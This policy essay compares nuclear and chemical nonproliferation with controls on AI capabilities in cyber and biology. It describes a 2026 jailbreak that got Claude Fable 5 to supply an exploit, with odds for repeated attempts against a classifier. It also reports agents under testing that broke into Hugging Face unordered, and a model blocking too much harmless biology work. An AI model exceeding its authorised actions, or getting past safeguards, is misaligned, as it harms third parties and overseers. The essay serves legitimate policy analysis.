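A software company can protect itself from an AI model that finds flaws in its code by using the model to find them first, whereas acquiring enriched uranium doesn't protect a city from a nuclear bomb. Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had anything similar.

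A security fix protects users only after it reaches them. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested GLM-5.3 on fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to its 200 million users. The model turned fixes into working attacks on six recent versions, for about $1,000 each. Defenders had done the difficult work of finding and fixing the flaws, but in the short time before users received the fixes, that work also helped attackers.

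The same race was visible across the software industry in October, when researchers disclosed so many critical flaws that people began calling the month "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, thinks this was when the cyber risks of AI models began to materialise. He guesses that more people and resources are now going into repairing software. He also cites a Wall Street Journal report that the specialists who respond to cyberattacks are strained, which seems to him a sign that the system is working. That is a fair reading if the surge leads to safer software, but that will take a long time, and attackers can use the flaws in the meantime.

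Toner only partly accepts the argument that defenders will always have better models because they get the best ones first. The events of July 2026 support her caution. A better model would not by itself have protected the water systems whose controllers were exposed to the internet with default passwords, because somebody still had to change the passwords. In biology, a model might help design a vaccine, but researchers would still have to test it and factories would have to make it while the disease spread.

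### Agents that act without a human decision

An AI agent can start an attack on its own, unlike a stored nuclear warhead or a barrel of sarin. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

Nobody ordered the break-in, so it wasn't misuse, and its target was a software platform rather than machinery that people depend on. But it exposes a weakness in nonproliferation, because a policy that only kept models away from unauthorised people would not have prevented it. The agents belonged to the company that had developed them, and no unauthorised person had obtained them. The incident is also relevant to misuse, because someone who sends agents to attack one company could unintentionally disable a hospital.

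Hugging Face used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which a hospital cannot do. Both claims can be true of different organisations, since Hugging Face has many AI engineers and most hospitals and water companies do not.

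AI agents also reduce the number of people an attack needs. Kimi K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in one of ten attempts. AISI estimates the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the testers gave the model initial access, so the result doesn't show that it could succeed against a well-protected company. But it suggests that a small group could soon attempt attacks that once required a team of specialists.

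### Which differences raise the risk

| Cause of spread or harm | Nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons | AI capabilities | Effect on risk, compared with nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce inputs | Fissile material | Few | Chips, mainly for training | Raises it |
| Copying | Every bomb needs new material | Every attack needs more chemicals | Nearly free once the parameters are public | Raises it |
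| Cost over time | Remains high | Low for common chemicals | Falls quickly for a fixed capability | Raises it |
| Visibility | Large plants | Small laboratories are easy to hide | Data centres are visible, copies are not | Raises it |
| Ownership | States | States and private industry | Mostly private companies | Raises it |
| Civilian value | Limited | Very high | Very high | Raises it, by making strict controls costly |
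| Human decision to attack | Needed | Needed | Not always needed | Raises it |
| Use in defence | Almost none against an explosion | Little | Considerable, especially for software | Lowers it |
| Harm without further steps | Can destroy a city | Can kill people nearby | None until it acts through something else | Lowers it |

Seven of the nine differences raise the risk, and six of those concern how many people get a capability and how hard it is to stop them. The two that lower the risk concern whether an attack succeeds and how many people it kills, and either could outweigh the seven that raise it. Chemical weapons were also cheap and hard to control, but they have rarely caused mass death.

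Horowitz and Kahn show that the controls that worked for uranium would not work as well for AI. This doesn't show that AI is less dangerous, though people who reject the nuclear comparison sometimes sound as if they have shown that. If AI can help somebody kill thousands of people, weaker controls make the danger greater, because that person faces fewer barriers to getting the means.

The size of the effect depends on the other numbers in the model of expected deaths. In the first invented example, 10 capable groups produced 10 expected deaths a year. If a failure of control raised the number of groups to 1,000 and nothing else changed, the total would be 1,000 deaths a year. If each successful attack also killed 10 people instead of 1,000, the total would stay at 10. The new groups might also be less likely to attempt an attack, a possibility the forecasters of 1963 overlooked. If the 990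 new groups were a hundredth as likely to attempt one as the original 10, and each successful attack again killed 1,000 people, the total would be about 20.

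## Choosing controls that fit the risk

If a government accepts that some misuse of AI could kill thousands of people, it can try to keep dangerous capabilities from attackers, make targets harder to damage, or forbid certain uses and punish offenders. Each approach fails if the risk lacks a feature the approach depends on, such as attackers needing a company's permission to use its model.

### Nonproliferation

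*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) contains the fullest proposal for keeping AI from terrorists. They think the threat of sabotage can restrain rival states, but terrorists are less predictable, so governments have to limit what they can do. The plan has three parts, each with a precedent in weapons control. Governments would track AI chips as they track fissile material and the ingredients of chemical weapons. Companies would guard their models' weights (parameters) as governments guard weapon designs. Developers would build safeguards into their models, much as companies that make DNA to order screen their customers.

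Hendrycks and colleagues write that export controls have helped make disasters with nuclear and chemical weapons rare. That is plausible for nuclear weapons, because fissile material is scarce. It is less plausible for chemical weapons, since Aum Shinrikyo bought what it needed through front companies and failed for other reasons.

Governments would track chips by requiring sellers to get a licence that names the chips, the buyer and any planned transfers. Officials would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there, using tamper-evident cameras like those that nuclear inspectors use. A chip can also calculate its location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by measuring how long signals take to arrive from several known places, and it could shut down if it was in the wrong country. Hendrycks and colleagues say these features would reduce smuggling but not end it.

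This part of the plan relies on dangerous capabilities requiring a lot of computing power. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used to create a model and its benchmark scores. That is a good reason to track chips to learn who can build the best models, but a poor reason to track them to stop terrorists, because the computing power needed for any fixed capability keeps falling. Missing chips would be an obvious sign of failure, but it would be worse if a small developer produced a dangerous model while every registered chip was in its proper place.

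Hendrycks and colleagues want companies to protect model weights from well-funded terrorists and from employees who might leak a model on principle, but they don't ask companies to withstand the best spies of a rival superpower. Defending against those spies could take years and would drive away foreign researchers. They say Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of the researchers at most American AI companies. They also propose an international agreement against publishing the weights of any model that matches an expert virologist.

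Guarding weights works only while few people have them. A public leak would be easy to notice, but a thief who kept quiet might never be caught. There may also be little time left for the proposed agreement. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored more than twice the expert average on one virology test, which doesn't prove that it has an expert's abilities, and open-weight models may soon score as well.

The safeguards include training a model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, and interrupting it when its internal activity suggests it is working on a weapon. Hendrycks and colleagues report that some systems have withstood tens of thousands of attempts to bypass them. They propose that governments test safeguards before release, and that developers be presumed partly responsible if someone uses their model to cause great harm.

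Safeguards only work if the attacker uses a model that its developer still controls, and they can fail even then. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) describes a case from June 2026. Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards, that got Claude Fable 5 to identify software flaws and in one case supply an exploit. The US government responded with export controls that forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide. The government lifted the controls after 19 days, when Anthropic had a new classifier, a small AI system that checks for and blocks harmful requests.

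The new classifier stops the jailbreak in over 99% of cases, but an attacker who can keep trying may still get through. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic said that whatever got through wouldn't be detailed enough to help an attacker. Still, the calculation is a good argument for knowing who the customers are, because banning someone after a few blocked requests works only if they can't open another account.

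Hendrycks and colleagues recommend several layers of defense because each has weaknesses, and one can stop what another misses. If three independent layers each stopped 90% of attackers, one in 1,000 would get past them all. But the layers are not independent when an attacker can avoid all three by downloading a comparable open-weight model.

### Graded access

A developer that keeps its model's weights private can give some users more help than others. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two models released on November 9 are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

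According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company's generally available models block most cyber work because cybersecurity is dual-use. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) describes three levels of access for those who qualify:

- Defence covers work such as analysing malicious software. Security teams, infrastructure operators and researchers with a record of reporting flaws can apply.
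- Red Team adds authorised attacks on an organisation's own defences, and only organisations can apply.
- Specialised has the fewest restrictions. It is for a small group authorised to test safety-critical systems such as power grids, and Anthropic vets each member together with the US government.

For graded access to work, most people must have no need for the most dangerous help, and the developer must be able to recognise those who do. Its main advantage is that defenders can start early. Between April and July 2026, partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that secure critical software, found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities.

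It also hinders legitimate users. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic reduced the number of biology requests Fable 5 blocked by about 85%, because the model had been blocking too much harmless work. Fable 5 continued to block requests on dual-use subjects such as virology and toxicology. Students of these subjects have a legitimate interest in them but may have no institution to vouch for them.

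Vetting can fail because it confirms people's identities more reliably than their intentions. The five cases of concerning biology research that Anthropic found among its users involved scientists, the kind of people a verification programme is likely to admit. A criminal could also steal a verified account. Misuse traced to approved users would be a sign of failure, as would outsiders repeatedly finding jailbreaks before the company does.

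The restricted period can also be short. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic at first thought no existing safeguards were good enough to release a model of this class, but released a public version less than three months later. After the release, the public's protection depended on the model's safeguards.

These controls are hard to apply to open-weight models, because developers can't check who uses them or withdraw them after release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) finds no widely adopted standard for deciding when to publish an advanced model's weights, and proposes that developers release models in stages, with more openness for those they have shown to be safe. This is sensible, provided the safety tests assume that users will remove the safeguards. In *The Next Mythos Moments*, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) want the US government's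 AI testing centre, CAISI, to develop such tests now. They fear that frightened officials will otherwise see a ban as their only choice.

### Adaptation buffers

Toner assumes that dangerous capabilities will spread. She calls the time between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. During this period, defenders know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. She would lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases for a limited time and by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier, for example with uplift trials.

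She accepts some nonproliferation but objects to making permanent denial the goal, since this would require ever more surveillance. A delay succeeds if people have done something useful by the time it ends.

The buffer in cybersecurity is short. In July 2026, AISI estimated it at four to seven months, but warned that this didn't predict how soon open-weight models would match the large gain in skill that closed models made in April. Uren (2026) suggests in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that the buffer may already be gone. He interprets a June warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, as an admission that nobody can now restrict powerful hacking capabilities to well-meaning users.

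Having time also doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it well. Aspen Digital's *beyond model restrictions* finds that the new frontier models have sped up the discovery of flaws but not their repair. Anthropic (2026) likewise says that cyber risk hasn't fallen enough, even though its partners found many flaws. The number of flaws still unrepaired after, say, 90 days would be a better measure of progress than the number found.

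Biology needs a longer buffer than software. Software companies could patch their programs within weeks of getting Mythos, but Leicht and Phillips-Robins point out that vaccines and stockpiles take far longer. Toner suggests screening DNA orders, monitoring for outbreaks, storing protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens. This work has to begin before a model with the dangerous capability exists. Toner thought it should already have started, because models were close to helping novices create known pathogens.

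She acknowledges that the approach could fail. Someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. Several threats might arrive at once. Or changing how infrastructure operators work might prove too hard.

### Adaptation at a water utility

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to plan for this by dividing the path to harm into five steps: somebody develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has a wider impact. Nonproliferation acts on the first two steps, while adaptation takes those as given and acts on the other three. Adaptation includes avoidance, which makes a dangerous use less likely; defence, which makes it less likely to succeed; and remedy, which limits the damage if it does.

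Bernardi and colleagues compare this with climate policy, in which cutting emissions and building sea walls are separate tasks. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, estimates that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation, such as sea walls. Bernardi and colleagues think work on advanced AI has put too much effort into changing the models.

An imaginary town of 20,000 people has one water treatment plant and two water towers. One operator covers the night shift from home, so the controllers are reachable over the internet. The dangerous use is an attacker telling an AI agent to take over the plant. The initial harm is that the town loses control of the pumps, and the impact is that people fall ill or go without water.

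| Stage | What the town can do | How it would notice a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Keep plant diagrams off public websites, and report break-in attempts so that police can investigate | Attempts keep rising and nobody faces charges |
| Defence | Take the controllers off the open internet, replace default passwords, share warnings with other utilities | A hired tester reaches a controller |
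| Remedy | Practise running the plant by hand, keep the towers full, connect the mains to a neighbouring town's | Staff can't run the plant by hand for a full day |

The town can do little about avoidance, especially if the attacker is abroad, so defence and remedy would help more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack has a 20% chance of taking control of the pumps, and that losing control has a 25% chance of leaving people without safe water for days. The overall chance of that outcome is 5%. If better security cuts the chance of losing control to 5%, and regular drills cut the chance that this leaves people without safe water for days to 5%, the overall chance falls to 0.25%. If a better AI model then defeats the new security, the chance of losing control goes back up to 20%. The overall chance is then 1%, a fifth of the original 5%, because the model doesn't affect whether the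 operator can turn a valve.

The measures also take different amounts of time. The operator can change a password in an afternoon and perhaps get the controllers off the internet within weeks, while replacing old equipment may have to wait for next year's budget. With a buffer of four to seven months, the town should do the quick jobs first and start drills straight away.

The harder problem is reaching every utility. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, so helping each of them within six months would mean reaching about 275 a day. Anthropic's new programme for infrastructure offers frontier models and on-site engineers to people who protect operational technology, but no company is likely to send engineers to every small town. The utilities most at risk are also the least likely to ask for help. Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle of assessing a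 risk, choosing a response, carrying it out and measuring whether it worked. A state that doesn't know how many of its utilities still use default passwords hasn't finished assessing the risk.

### Norms of conduct

Governments can also agree on how to behave without limiting what anyone owns. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, prefer such agreements to copying nuclear controls. They cite the 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal intellectual property through hacking, which did not require either country to give up its hackers. The American and Soviet navies likewise agreed to avoid dangerous manoeuvres near each other's ships without giving up any ships. The Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for what their companies do in space, and Klyman and Piliero think a similar rule could encourage governments to supervise AI companies. They also suggest that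 states warn each other about dangerous AI incidents or the start of large training runs.

Norms work only if the attacker is a state, or someone a state can control, and the state cares about its reputation or about retaliation. Their main advantage is that they don't go out of date when a better model appears. They are also cheap, and a government can adopt them while it is still debating other controls.

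The record in cyberspace is discouraging, though. In 2015 a United Nations group of experts that included Russians agreed that states shouldn't intentionally damage critical infrastructure in violation of international law. That December, Russian hackers cut off electricity in western Ukraine. A norm is also hard to enforce when nobody is sure who broke it, as after the attacks on Minnesota's water systems. If states went on attacking infrastructure and denying it without consequences, the norm would have failed. A group like Aum Shinrikyo would ignore it anyway.

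### An inspectorate like the IAEA

The best things for an international AI inspectorate to inspect are large data centres and the chips inside them. It could check that a declared centre has the chips its owner reported, and perhaps that the owner protects its model weights and has done the agreed safety tests. These checks would be most useful for a treaty between states that didn't trust each other. Toner doubts that controls built into chips would stop terrorists, but thinks they might help verify an agreement between the United States and China.

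Inspectors would have much more trouble deciding what a model is for because no special "mode" separates peaceful AI systems from harmful ones, as Klyman and Piliero observe. A system that helps design a drug might also help design a nerve agent. The agency would also have no way to find finished models on private computers. It could fail as the IAEA did in Iraq in the 1980s, when inspectors checked the declared sites but missed a secret weapons programme. The clearest sign of such a failure would be a powerful new model that could not be traced to any declared data centre.

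An inspectorate would therefore suit a race between governments better than a threat from small groups. Klyman and Piliero mention the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectorate, as a possible alternative. They would sort laboratories by how dangerous their work is, and have one agency authorise them and another shut them down. Separating those powers could also help within a country, since an agency that has approved a laboratory may be slow to admit its mistake.

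### A rule about purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans toxic chemicals except for permitted purposes. A similar rule for AI would criminalise using or adapting any model to make a weapon of mass destruction or damage vital infrastructure, but would permit the same work for defence, medicine or research. It would cover future models without restricting ordinary users.

American lawmakers have had a similar argument before. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have criminalised putting any bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version that passed applied only to people who knowingly aided a crime with their instructions. This change turned a ban on information into a rule about purpose that did not threaten chemistry teachers.

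But the Convention's limit on quantities has no good equivalent for AI, because a researcher and a terrorist each need only one copy of a model. Police would have to infer a suspect's purpose from other evidence, such as messages, purchases or the model provider's records. If the suspect ran an open-weight model on a private computer, there may be no provider records.

The rule would also add less than it seems to, because making a nerve agent and hacking a power station are already crimes in most countries. Its main benefit would be to let police act earlier, when somebody has adapted a model for an attack but hasn't yet bought chemicals or broken into a computer system. The rule wouldn't provide this benefit if prosecutors used it only after attacks.

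### The case against exceptional powers

Several of these controls would give governments unusual authority over what companies can publish and people can use. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, set out three features that make an intervention extraordinary:

- It is precautionary, restricting people because of harm that somebody expects but nobody has demonstrated.
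- It burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse.
- It bypasses normal lawmaking, for instance through an emergency declaration.

An intervention needs stronger justification the more of these features it has. The ban of June 2026 had all three. Officials acted in response to a jailbreak rather than an attack, customers around the world lost access, and Congress had no vote. Voluntary testing before release has these features to a much smaller degree, and Kapoor and Narayanan think it could give defenders useful time. They regard export controls on chips as a modest step.

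Their main objection to strict nonproliferation is that its restrictions would have to keep expanding. To enforce it, a government would need to restrict open-weight models, then paid access to closed ones, and might end up deciding what researchers can publish. It would also depend on a single barrier, which would fail if someone found a much cheaper way to train models. A country that had relied on that barrier would then have few other defences.

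Kapoor and Narayanan also argue from history that societies can adapt to alarming tools. The US government once treated strong encryption as a danger, restricted its export and investigated a programmer for releasing it. It later backed down, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Programs that find software flaws far faster than any person have been free to download for years, and defenders now rely on them. These examples are good evidence about software, though AI agents can also exploit the flaws they find, but they are weak evidence about biology, where nobody can send out a patch overnight. For biology, Kapoor and Narayanan propose screening DNA orders, tracking dangerous materials and paying trusted experts to look for gaps. These measures would help whether or not an attacker used AI.

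The strongest reply is that some harms are too large to wait for. Suppose an AI-assisted epidemic that would kill a million people has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening each year, which amounts to 1,000 expected deaths a year. A control that halved the chance would save 500 lives a year on average, but in nearly every year it would appear to have achieved nothing. A government that insisted on demonstrated harm would act only after a million people had died. Some steps are also irreversible, and Leicht and Phillips-Robins stress that officials can't undo the release of an open-weight model.

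I would be wrong to treat this reply as a blank cheque, and the arithmetic itself supplies the limit.

Multiplying the chance of an attack by the deaths it would cause can support a control even when the chance is one in 1,000, but an invented probability ten times higher would make the expected deaths ten times higher too. The argument also assumes that the control works. If open-weight models make a ban useless within months, the ban will save few lives, however deadly the epidemic would be.

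The possibility of a rare disaster is therefore a stronger argument for spending early than for exceptional powers. Vaccine research and DNA screening are also precautions, and a legislature can fund or require them through ordinary legislation. The exceptional measure with the best case is a short delay in releasing model weights that would give many people serious help with a biological weapon, because the harm could be enormous and nobody could reverse the release. Such a delay should have a published standard, an end date and a way to appeal.

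Both sides see a danger in failing to prepare, so they agree more than their slogans suggest. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that governments that neglect resilience will be forced into harsher measures later, and Leicht and Phillips-Robins expect unprepared officials to overreact. Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that resilience gets neglected because it requires funding from legislatures and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a company with one order.

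### Matching controls to cases

| Case | Controls that fit best | Feature they rely on | Main weakness | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with making weapons | Safeguards, graded access and guarded weights for closed models; screening of DNA orders and dangerous materials; a purpose rule | The attacker needs both advice and physical materials | An open-weight model may give the same advice | Testers get dangerous help from a model, or a supplier fills a test order it should have refused |
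| Attacks on infrastructure | Early access for defenders; secured controllers; manual operation and backups; norms between states | Deaths depend on how long a vital service is down | Thousands of small operators lack staff and money | Known flaws stay open for months, or staff fail drills |
| Capabilities already available in open-weight models | Adaptation; a purpose rule; tests before the next open release | Attackers still have to get past physical obstacles and prepared defenders | Nobody can recall the copies, and biological defences take years | New open-weight models gain dangerous skills faster than defenders can prepare |
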